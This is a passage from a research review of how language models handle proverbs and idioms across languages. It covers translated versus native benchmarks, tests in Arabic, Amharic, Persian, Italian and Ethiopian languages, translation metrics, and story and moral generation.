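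A model may also do better in the local language because the language shows where a question comes from. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,610 practical questions in 14 languages, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, got 44.48% right. The questions were written without explicit hints about the culture, so a model has to infer it from clues, and the language is an obvious one. If somebody asks in Chinese which flowers to bring to a festival in late August, a Chinese festival is a good guess, but the same question in English could be about a festival anywhere. A model that did worse on the English translation might only have lost that clue. The same could be true of MAPS, where changing XiaoMing to Michael removed a sign that the proverb was Chinese.

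The counter-evidence comes from a study with more careful translations. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write difficult reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, then produce English versions that kept the logic of each question rather than its exact words. On the questions about culture and tradition, the 14 models tested averaged 5.0 points worse in English for the French questions, but 3.5 points better for the Spanish ones and 1.4 better for the Chinese ones. The selection of questions somewhat favors English, because the researchers kept a question only if at least three of five leading models had failed it in the original language. Some of those failures would have been due to chance and not recurred in English. Even so, the results show no sign of a large, general penalty for translation.

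The quality of the translation matters. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages. They paid people to translate the English questions into the other 30 languages and the rest into English, and they also made machine translations of everything. All 11 models they tested scored lower on average with the machine translations than with the human ones. Even with human translations, GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher on local questions in the local language than in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher. These differences are about the size of mT0's, but they come from a much larger set of questions and compare the same questions in both languages.

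### The case against translated benchmarks

All of these experiments translate local material into English, mainly as a diagnostic. In practice, translation usually goes the other way. Developers who want to know how good a model is in Swedish or Bengali often translate an English benchmark, because it's cheap and gives them matching questions in every language.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, make two objections to translated tests. First, translation introduces errors and awkward phrasing, so a wrong answer may come from the translation rather than the model. Second, a translated test keeps the assumptions of the culture it came from. A model that passes has shown that it can handle English speakers' analogies in another language, but not that it can reason the way speakers of that language do. They give the example of an Arabic proverb that no translated English test would contain,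 "He who does not know the falcon will roast it." The falcon is a prestigious bird in Arab culture, so the proverb is about failing to appreciate something valuable.

A translated benchmark can keep much of its source culture, and MMLU is an example. *Global MMLU* (2024) had people label a sample of its questions by whether they required knowledge of a particular culture or region. Of those that did, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4.0% South Asia and 3.1% East Asia. Among the Western ones, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. A Bengali translation of MMLU would therefore test far more knowledge about America than about Bengal.

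Hupkes and Bogoychev found that for some languages, a model's score differed by up to 22 points depending on whether the questions were local or translated from English, but the ranking of the 11 models stayed the same. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for deciding which model is better overall, but still mislead a developer about how well any of them serves speakers of a given language.

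Comparisons with people's judgments also favor native tests. Lin, Liu and Li cite a review of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which scores on translated benchmarks correlated at 0.47 with local people's judgments, compared with 0.68 for benchmarks originally written in the language. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of translated and native tests overlooked the fact that a strong model will do well on almost any test. Two tests can therefore rank models similarly without measuring the same thing.

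To allow for this, they gave 29 models translated versions of MMLU and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They then tested whether a model's translated MMLU score helped to predict its native score after accounting for its size and how well it read the language. For a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 13% of the variation between models. For questions about Swedish people and events, it added nothing detectable. Format may explain part of this difference, because the second test was the only one in which models had to write their own answers. But the results across all seven comparisons fit the idea that a translated test is useful to the extent that it covers the same material as the native one, since a medical exam has much more in common with its American equivalent than a set of questions about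 Swedish celebrities does.

The review *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two ways developers have dealt with the problem. They can keep the translated benchmark, have people mark the questions that depend on a particular culture, as *Global MMLU* did, and report those separately. Or they can start from local material, such as a country's own school exams. Marking the questions shows where a translated test is biased but can't add missing material, so a test of Arabic or Amharic proverbs has to start from the proverbs themselves.

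## Proverb tests written in the language itself

Since 2024, several teams have built tests from proverbs in Amharic, Arabic, Persian, Japanese, Italian and Portuguese. The main scores range from barely above chance to almost perfect. Some of that variation comes from the languages, but much of it depends on what the model has to do with the proverb and which wrong answers it has to reject.

### One proverb, several tasks

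Attia and colleagues gave their 22 models several tasks on the same 198 Arabic proverbs. On average, the models chose the correct meaning from two options 87% of the time, but they supplied a missing last word only 11% of the time, compared with 75% for English proverbs. Part of the difference may be because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a model could know a proverb but spell its last word differently from the answer key. A researcher who ran only the completion task would have badly underestimated how many of these proverbs the models could interpret.

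Writing an explanation is harder than choosing one. When the models explained the Arabic proverbs in their own words, another language model gave their explanations an average score of 3.06 out of 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 3.89.

Those proverbs came from *Jawaher*, a larger collection that Magdy, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gathered from 20 varieties of Arabic. They had seven models from 2024 explain ten proverbs per dialect, and two people trained in linguistics and translation rated the explanations. GPT-4o's Arabic explanations scored 4.26 out of 5 for correctness but 3.61 for depth and detail. Although the models were asked to include background stories where they would help, none of the English explanations did.

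A model could explain a proverb's meaning correctly without knowing the history behind it. Attia and colleagues discuss the Egyptian proverb "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers," which means that you shouldn't try to outsmart experts. Water-sellers used to live together and carry water from the Nile to other neighborhoods, and newcomers sometimes made the mistake of trying to sell it where everyone already had plenty.

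Attia and colleagues found that models were worse at using Egyptian idioms than at recognising their meaning. In tests of 150 idioms, with two options per question, the models chose the right meaning 79% of the time but chose the idiom that fitted a sentence only 64% of the time. Corrected for chance, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.29. When the question about meaning also included the sentence, the average rose from 79% to 89%, so much of what looks like knowledge of an idiom can come from the words around it.

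Another task is to match a proverb to a new situation. For *BRoverbs*, Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025) had GPT-4 write three short stories for each of 193 Brazilian proverbs, then checked the stories by hand. From five options, a model picks either the proverb that fits a story or the story that fits a proverb. Six commercial models from 2024 scored between 94% and 98%.

The wrong options are random, which makes the task easy. In one item, the proverb is "What comes easy, goes easy", and the right story is about a man who wins money gambling and soon spends it all. The wrong stories include one about a homesick student and one about a chess championship. Anyone who understands the words of the proverb can rule those out, even if they have never heard it in Brazil.

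### ADAGE: choosing between similar proverbs

Haj Ahmed and Grissom also had models pick the proverb that fits a story, but they deliberately chose tempting wrong options. They built their tests with ADAGE, a procedure that works in any language that has a collection of proverbs with explanations. The three tests, called CAPR, are made from 822 Arabic proverbs (taken from Jawaher), 484 Amharic ones and 69 Japanese ones.

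A language model gives each proverb a short theme in English, such as "patience and perseverance", and software sorts similar themes into groups. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, then writes ten modern scenarios for each proverb in the proverb's own language. Each has a different setting, such as a workplace, a family or a sports team, and should illustrate the proverb without reusing its main words. Automatic filters remove scenarios whose wording is too close to the proverb's. One native speaker per language read a sample of 100 scenarios and found them all coherent and culturally appropriate.

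Each scenario comes with the right proverb and three wrong ones:

- one from the same theme group as the right answer;
- a near-match from another group, which is the proverb there whose text is most similar to the right answer by a numerical measure;
- one from a different group, picked at random.

In one Japanese item, a math teacher checks exam papers twice with an electronic scan and proofreads them for typos before handing them out. The right answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", which recommends caution. The option from the same theme group is "An inch ahead is darkness", about not knowing the future, and the random one is "Ten people, ten colors", about how people differ. The near-match is "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell". Seven of the 14 models got this item wrong, four of them by choosing the near-match. That choice is understandable because a careful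 teacher may well be experienced, but the story is about checking.

In July 2026, Haj Ahmed and Grissom published results for 14 open models released in 2024 and 2025, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They compared these results with scores on ePiC, an earlier English test that also involves matching stories to proverbs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

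| Model | English (5 options) | Arabic (4 options) | Amharic (4 options) | Japanese (4 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.8 | 65.5 | 28.9 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.5 | 63.3 | 32.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 55.0 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The best scores of any model were 70.1% in Arabic, 41.3% in Amharic and 93.0% in Japanese.

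In Haj Ahmed and Grissom's results, nine of the 14 models scored higher in Japanese than in English, including the four that did best in English. This contradicts their abstract, which claims that models that do well in English struggle on all three tests, with accuracy 12 to 52 points lower. The 12-point drop comes from Arabic and the 52-point drop from Amharic.

The raw drops from English are slightly too small, because the English test has five options and the others have four, so guessing produces a lower score in English. Corrected for chance, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.79 in English, 0.60 in Arabic, 0.22 in Amharic and 0.81 in Japanese. The correction also reduces the nine models to eight, because the smallest was only guessing in both languages.

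The number of options matters less than the other differences between the tests. People wrote the English stories, while a language model wrote the rest. The English test also doesn't use ADAGE's system for choosing wrong answers, so some of the drop in Arabic could come from harder wrong answers. The Japanese test has only 100 items, which at ten scenarios per proverb covers about ten proverbs.

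A tempting option that was meant to be wrong can also turn out to be right. Almeida and colleagues found this problem even with random options. They reviewed every question that at least one of four commercial models had missed, and changed about 35% of them. ADAGE deliberately includes a proverb on the same theme among the wrong options, and relies mostly on a similarity limit and three language-model judges to catch items with two good answers. On 107 of the 1,222 Arabic items, at most one of the 14 models chose the official answer. Some of those items may be faulty rather than hard.

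Haj Ahmed and Grissom describe a score of 70.1% on the Arabic test as well below human performance, but the human score they give is from the English test, where crowd workers got 70%. Having Arabic speakers take the Arabic test could settle whether 70.1% is below human performance.

### MasalBench: Persian proverbs and their English equivalents

*MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026) compares two tasks in Persian. The first has 1,000 short dialogues and resembles MAPS, but its wrong answers are better. In one dialogue, Sara asks for news of Bahram, who was supposed to help find a place to live. Maryam tells her to forget it, because if he made a hundred knives, not one would have a handle. She means that he doesn't keep his promises. The wrong options are that he is a bad knife-maker (the literal reading), that he starts many jobs and finishes none (plausible but wrong), and that he is dangerous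 (irrelevant).

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 90% and 94%. When they were wrong, they usually chose the plausible misreading. No model chose the literal reading of the proverb more than about 2% of the time.

The second task has 700 questions. Each gives a Persian proverb and two English ones, and the model picks the English proverb closest in meaning. For "Where there is no meat, the beetroot is a champion", the answer is "In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king". The wrong option, "One man's meat is another man's poison", shares the word "meat" with the Persian proverb. Scores were much lower on this task, from 65% to 79%.

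Even those scores on the equivalents are inflated, because a model choosing between two options can guess right half the time. DeepSeek V3.1, a large Chinese open model, scored 94.3% on the dialogues and 70.3% on the equivalents, which become 0.92 and 0.41 after correcting for chance. The correction also matters when comparing different tests. Gemma scored 70.1% on ADAGE's Arabic items, almost the same as DeepSeek's 70.3%, but its corrected score is 0.60.

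Kalhor and Bahrak attribute the lower scores to gaps in cultural knowledge and analogical reasoning. That may be right, but the second task also removes the dialogue, which raised scores by about ten points in the experiment with Egyptian idioms. The answer key is another concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed both English proverbs for each question, and Kalhor and Bahrak checked them. They acknowledge that English equivalents of Persian proverbs are rare, so many of the key's answers are probably only approximate. It would help to know how often people fluent in both languages agree with the key.

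The models could also write at most five tokens (short pieces of text), which is enough to answer with a letter. Two of the eight, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B, are reasoning models, which normally write out many steps before they answer. Kalhor and Bahrak report that reasoning models did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the dialogues, but they don't explain whether the limit cut the reasoning off. If it did, the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. R1 still had the best score on the equivalents, nine points ahead of V3.1.

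### ProverbEval: prompt language and option order

In *ProverbEval*, Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language of the instructions matters. They collected proverbs in English and four Ethiopian languages: Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and Ge'ez. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Aya-101 and Llama 3, did three tasks, and language affected each task differently.

In the first task, models chose a proverb's meaning from four options. The researchers changed only the language of the instructions, and most models did better when these were in English. With the options in the local language, Llama 3 70B averaged 41% across the four Ethiopian languages with English instructions and 27% with local ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Aya-101's average fell from 54% to 47%, although local instructions improved its score by about 3 points in Amharic and 8 in Tigrinya.

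Each of these averages covers three wordings of the instructions. With the instructions in Ge'ez, Aya-101 scored 30% on two wordings and 74% on the third. It averaged 75% with English instructions, so most of the apparent drop with Ge'ez instructions comes from two wordings.

GPT-4o's averages are misleading. With the English instruction "Which choice are similar?", it scored exactly 0% in all four Ethiopian languages when the options were in the local language, though random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4o had to write out its answers, and a program then extracted the letter, so the program probably couldn't find one.

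The first wording gives a fairer comparison in Amharic, where GPT-4o scored 63% with English instructions and 64% with Amharic ones. In the other three languages, its score fell below chance when the instructions were in the local language, which again suggests a scoring problem. So there is reasonable evidence that English instructions helped the weaker models of 2024, but no good evidence that they helped the strongest one.

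In the second task, the models chose a proverb's missing word from four options. The instructions were always in English, so this task can't show any effect of prompt language.

In the third test, the models wrote a proverb to fit a description. The instructions were always in English, but the description was in either English or the proverb's language. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 with ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the answer shares with the real proverb. For Afaan Oromo proverbs, GPT-4o scored 17 when the description was in Afaan Oromo and 3 when it was in English. For English proverbs, it scored 50.

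Azime and colleagues think descriptions in the local language help because they contain culturally specific terms. But a description in Afaan Oromo may just share words with the proverb, and a model that repeated those words would score higher even if it produced the wrong proverb. Either way, the scores are too low for the models to have reproduced many of the proverbs.

The order of the options made a far bigger difference than the language of the instructions. Llama 3 8B averaged 73% when the right meaning always came first and 9% when it always came last. On English proverbs alone, its score fell from 89% to 24%. The larger Llama 3 70B was much steadier in English, at 80% and 72%, but on Tigrinya proverbs with English options it fell from 59% to 9%. A preference for one letter matters most when a model doesn't know the answer, and many of these models score close to 25% when the options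 are shuffled.

### ProverbIT: when the right ending is missing

Italian has far more text available than Amharic, and most leading models can complete common Italian proverbs. But many of them fail a multiple-choice test introduced in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025). For each of 100 proverbs, the test offers four invented false endings and a fifth option, "None of the other answers", which is always correct. For "Actions speak louder than words", the false endings would be one that sounds similar ("prouder than swords"), a literal synonym ("at higher volume compared to speech"), an opposite ("quieter than words") and a trivial one ("when they do").

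They also had the models complete each proverb freely and ran a version of the test with the true ending added as an option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 13 models, all released by mid-2025.

| Model | Completes the proverb | True ending offered | True ending missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 91 | 98 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 96 | 99 | 73 |
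| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93 | 94 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 92 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 75 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 48 | 4 |

Nine of the 13 models scored 92% or more on multiple-choice questions that included the true ending, and most of those nine did better than when they completed the proverb themselves. The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't explain the steep drop in scores, which occurs when the true ending is missing and the model has to reject every option.

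The models' most common mistake is choosing the synonym, which accounts for 87% of o3's errors. Two of the models show their full reasoning, and Mensa and colleagues found that it often included the true ending before the model chose a false one. In one case, DeepSeek R1 correctly gave *luccica* ("glitters") as the ending of the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold" and noted that no option had that word. It then concluded that *lucida* ("polishes") was close enough.

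Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorized patterns rather than a deeper understanding of the proverbs. The test does not seem able to show this, because a model can pass from memory alone, by comparing each option with the wording it remembers. DeepSeek had the proverb and its rough meaning right but accepted a paraphrase when the instructions required the exact words. Llama 4 Maverick scored 6%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, so it was biased against "None of the other answers". Earlier models had similar trouble on MAPS when asked to pick the wrong meaning.

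Some errors came from poor knowledge of proverbs. Qwen 3 recalled "far from the eyes, far from the heart" as "far from the eyes, close to the heart", and chose the false ending that matched. Other errors were unrelated to proverbs. In 14 of Qwen's 113 wrong responses, its reasoning reached the correct answer, but it then gave a different letter.

### Weak language or weak cultural reasoning?

ADAGE's Amharic results look mostly like a problem with understanding the language. Aya 23 8B answered C on 611 of the 716 items, and Aya Expanse 8B answered B on 480. Gemma 3 27B spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters in Arabic, but in Amharic it chose C 266 times and A 75 times. Across all the models, the Amharic errors were divided almost equally among the three kinds of wrong answer, one of which was a random proverb. Models that understood the text should have found the random proverb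 easier to reject than the other two.

Badly written Amharic items would produce the same pattern. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the three judge models flagged 35% of the Amharic items, compared with 4% of the Arabic ones. Removing the flagged items changed the top five models' scores by no more than 1.3 points, but the judges may be too weak in Amharic to find the badly written items. In either case, these scores are very weak evidence of whether the models can reason with Ethiopian common ground.

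Azime and colleagues machine-translated the proverbs into English to get around the language problem. With both the proverbs and the answer options in English, Llama 3 70B's average over Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya rose from 32% to 39%, still far below its 72% on English proverbs. The remaining gap could be cultural, or it could come from poor translations, like some of the Chinese ones in the MAPS experiment.

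Models don't always score higher in languages with more resources. With English instructions, Aya-101 scored 75% on Ge'ez proverbs and 48% on Amharic ones, even though Ge'ez has no native speakers today. Azime and colleagues point out that the Ge'ez proverbs come mainly from the Bible and a single collection, so models may have learned the content from other sources.

The Arabic results are a more plausible case of weak cultural reasoning. Gemma 3 27B chose the near-match much more often than the random proverb, so it clearly read the Arabic well enough to be misled in the intended way. But telling apart proverbs with related meanings might be just as hard in English. Haj Ahmed and Grissom could test this by running their procedure on English proverbs, which would provide a baseline with the same kinds of wrong answer.

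Weak Persian doesn't explain the trouble with Persian equivalents either, because the same models interpreted over 90% of the dialogues correctly. The models probably have difficulty connecting two traditions of proverbs, although the size of that difficulty is uncertain because the answer key is approximate. Results for the Egyptian idioms show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 95% of their meanings but chose the right idiom for a sentence only 85% of the time.

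All of these results may be out of date for the best models. A literature search found no proverb results for the strongest models released in 2026, and the commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The same is true of *FFE-Hallu* (2026), another Persian benchmark, which tests whether models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can spot invented proverbs and idioms. ADAGE, whose wrong answers are the hardest to rule out, has no published scores for any commercial model.

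## What happens to a proverb when a model translates or retells it

Most of the proverb tests so far have a model pick an answer from a list. Users more often want a model to write something, such as a translation or a story. That text can keep a proverb's message but lose its image, its wording or the kind of people it was about, and a multiple-choice question can't detect the loss.

### Three ways to translate a proverb

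The Arabic proverb "He who does not know the falcon will roast it" is about failing to appreciate something valuable. This literal translation keeps the falcon, but a reader who doesn't know the bird's standing in Arab culture may not see why roasting one would be a waste. A paraphrase such as "People waste things when they don't know their value" makes the point clear, but it loses the falcon and no longer sounds like a proverb.

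A translator can also use an established English proverb with a similar lesson. Alshaalan and colleagues pair this one with "You never miss the water till the well runs dry." English speakers will immediately understand it and recognize it as a proverb, but it keeps nothing Arab from the original and changes the lesson slightly. People learn the value of water when the well runs dry, but the person who roasts the falcon may never find out what it was worth.

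The best choice depends on the purpose. A film subtitle has to make sense in a couple of seconds, while a reader of a book on Arab folklore would want the translation to keep the falcon.

Asking a model for an equivalent proverb in another language carries an extra risk, because the model may make one up. *FFE-Hallu* tested six models on 200 English idioms and proverbs, all of which have a Persian equivalent, by asking for the closest one. GPT-4.1 did best. 65% of its answers were real Persian expressions with the right meaning, 10% were real expressions with the wrong meaning, and 25% were literal translations or inventions. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 94% were literal translations or inventions. A user who is still learning Persian would have trouble telling an invented proverb from a real one.

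### Choosing a translation and writing one

R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, compared how models performed on two tests of idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. In one, the models translated each expression into English. In the other, they chose between a literal translation and one that gave the intended meaning. For one expression, the options were "There is dough in his belly" and "He is an evasive person."

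Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the best translations. A Gemini model rated its translations of expressions without context 2.96 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, second only to GPT-4.1's 3.13. But when Claude had to choose the intended meaning, it was right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The effect of worked examples suggests why. With six examples in the prompt, Atlas-Chat 27B, an open model trained for Moroccan Arabic, rose from 38% to 84% on the multiple-choice questions, while the score for its own translations barely changed (2.37 to 2.40). The examples probably showed the model which kind of translation counted as correct, since a literal translation is still a translation. So a multiple-choice score can understate or overstate how well a model translates.

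### Language models and dedicated translation systems

*Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turned most of MAPS into a translation test between English and German, Bengali, Indonesian and Chinese, in both directions. Annotators corrected machine-generated English translations of the non-English proverbs. For the English proverbs, they supplied an equivalent from their own language where they could. Software compares a model's output with these reference translations.

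A second test uses proverbs from film and television subtitles, along with the lines around them. The researchers filtered the examples with software and then had people check them, which left 4,982. They found too few to test translation into or out of Bengali, or from Indonesian into English.

They used three automatic scores:

- BLEU counts how many of a translation's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference. It averages these proportions and lowers the result if the translation is too short.
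- chrF++ is the character-based score from ProverbEval with single words and pairs of words added. It gives some credit for "walked" when the reference has "walking".
- COMET is a neural network that reads the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts how a person would rate the translation. Its developers trained it on human ratings of earlier machine translations.

The table gives some COMET scores for translation out of English. NLLB is a family of systems that only translate. ALMA-R is a language model specialized for translation, and the other two are general language models.

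| System | Alone, literal | Alone, figurative | In conversation, literal | In conversation, figurative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-3.3B | 67.99 | 60.60 | 85.34 | 80.32 |
| ALMA-R 13B | 62.55 | 55.56 | 84.94 | 80.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.49 | 65.24 | 86.29 | 84.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.62 | 63.45 | 87.22 | 84.60 |

The best general models translated standalone proverbs better than NLLB. When the proverbs appeared in conversation, NLLB nearly matched those models on literal proverbs but stayed about four points behind on figurative ones. ALMA-R and Mistral 7B, which are also language models, did worse than even the smallest NLLB system on standalone proverbs translated out of English, probably because they had little training in Bengali or Indonesian.

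Adding the preceding lines of dialogue raised GPT-4o mini's score on figurative proverbs by 1.0 point when translating from English and 2.2 points when translating into English. Adding an explanation of the proverb raised the score by less than 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues infer that the models can already interpret the proverbs. However, the preceding lines came with their translations, so the prompt also contained up to five samples of the subtitler's style, and some of the gain may come from imitating it.

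All the systems did reasonably well between German and English, and Bengali was the hardest language. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to cultural closeness. Neighboring cultures often use the same image in their proverbs. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out that the equivalent of "once bitten, twice shy" in both Swedish and German is about a burnt child who avoids the fire, so a literal translation between the two languages works. But German also has far more training text than Bengali and is closer to English in vocabulary and grammar, and the study can't separate these effects from cultural closeness.

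### Why a good translation can get a low score

When a model translates proverbs into English, a literal rendering scores well because most of the references are corrected translations that stay close to the original wording. The references for translation out of English are native equivalents, so a literal rendering or a paraphrase scores badly even if a reader would understand it. Wang and colleagues didn't expect that, when translating into English, most of the general models would get higher BLEU scores on figurative proverbs than on literal ones. The closeness of the English references to the original wording may explain this result, since a figurative proverb is no harder than a literal one to translate word for word.

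A suitable translation of a proverb can still lose points for its wording. For the reference "Spare the rod and spoil the child", an exact copy scored 100 on BLEU, 100 on chrF++ and 95 on COMET, while "Discipline brings forth filial children" scored 0, 14 and 60. BLEU and chrF++ only match words and letter sequences, and the two sentences share almost none. COMET is supposed to recognize paraphrases, but its score was still 35 points lower. Some of that drop may be fair, because the paraphrase turns a warning into a promise of reward.

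In another example, the difference in COMET scores is harder to justify. The reference translation was "Distance determines the stamina of a horse." A translation that began "Distance reveals" scored 83, and an otherwise identical one that began "A long journey reveals" scored 72.

Wang and colleagues found these examples by searching five million pairs of translations. They looked for pairs in which a separate measure rated both translations about equally close to the reference, but all three scores rated them very differently. Less than half a percent of the pairs (22,704) qualified. The search shows how the scores can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

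In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had people rate 900 English translations of Chinese texts containing idioms. Scores for the full translations from two automatic metrics, COMET and BLEU, correlated with these ratings at 0.39 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three metrics that don't use a reference translation correlated at only 0.09 to 0.15.

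Metrics that don't need a reference translation matter because a company that already had a good translation wouldn't need to score another one. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested eleven such metrics, and ten language models acting as judges, on pairs of literal and idiomatic translations in nine languages. For example, one English sentence contains "it's all Greek to me", which makes little sense when translated literally into Greek, because a Greek speaker would say that it looks Chinese. Most of the metrics and judges preferred literal translations like that one. Only two versions of Google's MetricX-24 and one language model, Gemma 4 31B, consistently rated the idiomatic translations higher.

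This also casts some doubt on the subtitle test. Wang and colleagues filtered their subtitles partly with a CometKiwi metric that is not one of those exceptions, so they may have discarded some of the more idiomatic translations.

A model can be a much better judge of translations when it has a reference. In the Moroccan study, a Gemini model that saw the human-approved translation gave ratings that correlated at 0.82 with the average human rating.

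### Stories written from translated proverbs

Alshaalan and colleagues studied how models use proverbs as the basis for stories. They took 414 proverbs in 15 languages from Tatoeba, a collection of sentences that volunteers translate. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 mini) wrote one story from the original English or Arabic proverb and another from a translated version, producing 12,970 stories in total.

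To compare two stories, the researchers turned each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that software computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated:

semantic shift = 1 − cos(original, translated)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a shift of 0 means no measurable change. Llama's stories had a cosine similarity of 0.87, a shift of 0.13. Alshaalan and colleagues conclude that the meaning largely survives translation. But all the stories are short, modern tales that end with a moral, which would make them fairly similar whatever the proverb. Scoring stories based on unrelated proverbs would show how much of the 0.87 is due to the shared lesson.

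In one pair of stories, the lesson is the same, that good can come out of bad, but the main character's role differs. The Arabic proverb led to a story about Sarah, who is worried about her sick grandfather and learns from her grandmother that even illness can be a chance to grow. The English counterpart, "It's an ill wind that blows nobody any good", led to one about Noor, who helps a football team turn a match disrupted by a storm into a celebration. Unlike Sarah, Noor takes charge herself, and her story has no family in it.

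In another pair, the lesson changed. "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" is about carrying on in spite of critics. A model given the Arabic version wrote about a traveler who rescues a puppy that later protects his caravan, with the moral that unexpected companions can help us. Alshaalan and colleagues present this as a case of preserved meaning. They chose their examples from pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same lesson.

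They also tried to measure social power. For each person or thing in a story, they calculated:

power score = e · average(dominant, leader, control) − e · average(weak, victim, oppressed)

Here e is the embedding of the person or thing, each word stands for its own embedding, and the dot measures similarity. When the proverb was translated, the average score stayed about the same for people and things that act in the stories, but fell somewhat for those that are acted on.

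Six words probably can't measure power in this way. The score reflects which words an entity is associated with, so a grandmother who makes the decisions could easily score lower than a manager who follows orders. The entities whose scores rose with translated proverbs included "struggle", "hardship", "plight" and "pity", none of which can have power over anybody. The three words for weakness are also all unpleasant, so the score may partly measure how grim a passage is. Alshaalan and colleagues got similar trends with other word lists, but that only shows the result doesn't depend on these six words. A better check would be to ask readers who is in charge in a sample of the stories.

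Among 500 highly ranked pairs of stories in the study, 96% showed a change in who acts and 69% a change in power. The ranking formula gives extra points for those changes, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the changes are in the other pairs.

The main prompt also told the models to make the stories "culturally neutral", which partly explains their lack of local color. A second prompt without that instruction produced larger shifts. The study didn't compare these shifts with those from rewording a proverb in the same language, which might change the characters just as much.

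### Morals that people and models draw from the same stories

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and seven models to write morals for plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country. They machine-translated every summary into all 14 of the countries' main languages. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral for it, which gave 588 human-written morals. The models were instructed to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned.

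After reading a summary of a Dutch detective novel, a French reader drew the moral that not all truths are good to reveal, and a Korean reader that not knowing is sometimes a remedy. Both morals are close to common proverbs in the readers' languages. GPT-4o mentioned justice in almost all of its 14 morals, including the French and Korean ones.

Wu and Piper also measured similarity with embeddings. Morals that two people wrote in the same language for the same story had an average similarity of 0.43. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly closer to the human-written ones, at 0.47. Across languages, people's morals had a similarity of about 0.42, compared with 0.57 for Gemini's and 0.68 for GPT-4o's. Wu and Piper conclude that the models show much less cultural variety than people.

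A model's morals may be similar across languages because the model is in effect a single writer answering 14 times. People who shared a language agreed with each other only about 0.01 more than people who didn't, so nearly all the human variety came from individuals. One person who wrote morals in 14 languages would probably repeat herself too. The results show that one model can't replace a varied group of readers. To show that it flattens cultures, the researchers would need several answers from each model in each language, to see whether answers in the same language are more alike than answers in different languages.

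Readers didn't seem to mind the sameness. In a survey with 2,100 comparisons, people in the same 14 language groups chose the better of two morals for a story. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even people from their own group. When people had written both morals, readers strongly preferred one written for that story and slightly preferred one from their own group. The survey may understate the preference for morals from their own group. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o translate every moral into another language before translating it into the reader's, so that all were treated alike, and a moral that echoes a proverb could easily lose its familiar wording in the process.

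The main prompt was in English, but the story and the moral were in the local language. Wu and Piper also tested GPT-4o and Gemini with the whole prompt in the local language. The morals became longer, more tied to the plot and less similar to people's morals. They were still much more alike across languages than people's were. For a Brazilian novel, Gemini's morals mentioned tragedy in 9 of the 14 languages when the whole prompt was in the local language, and in none when the main prompt was in English.

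A model can also rely too heavily on a local image. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." in English, 20 times for each of five countries and 20 times with no country named. For India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death were about a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. For China, most were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old Chinese idiom. By the researchers' measure, the metaphors for death were two to three times as varied when the prompt didn't name a country.

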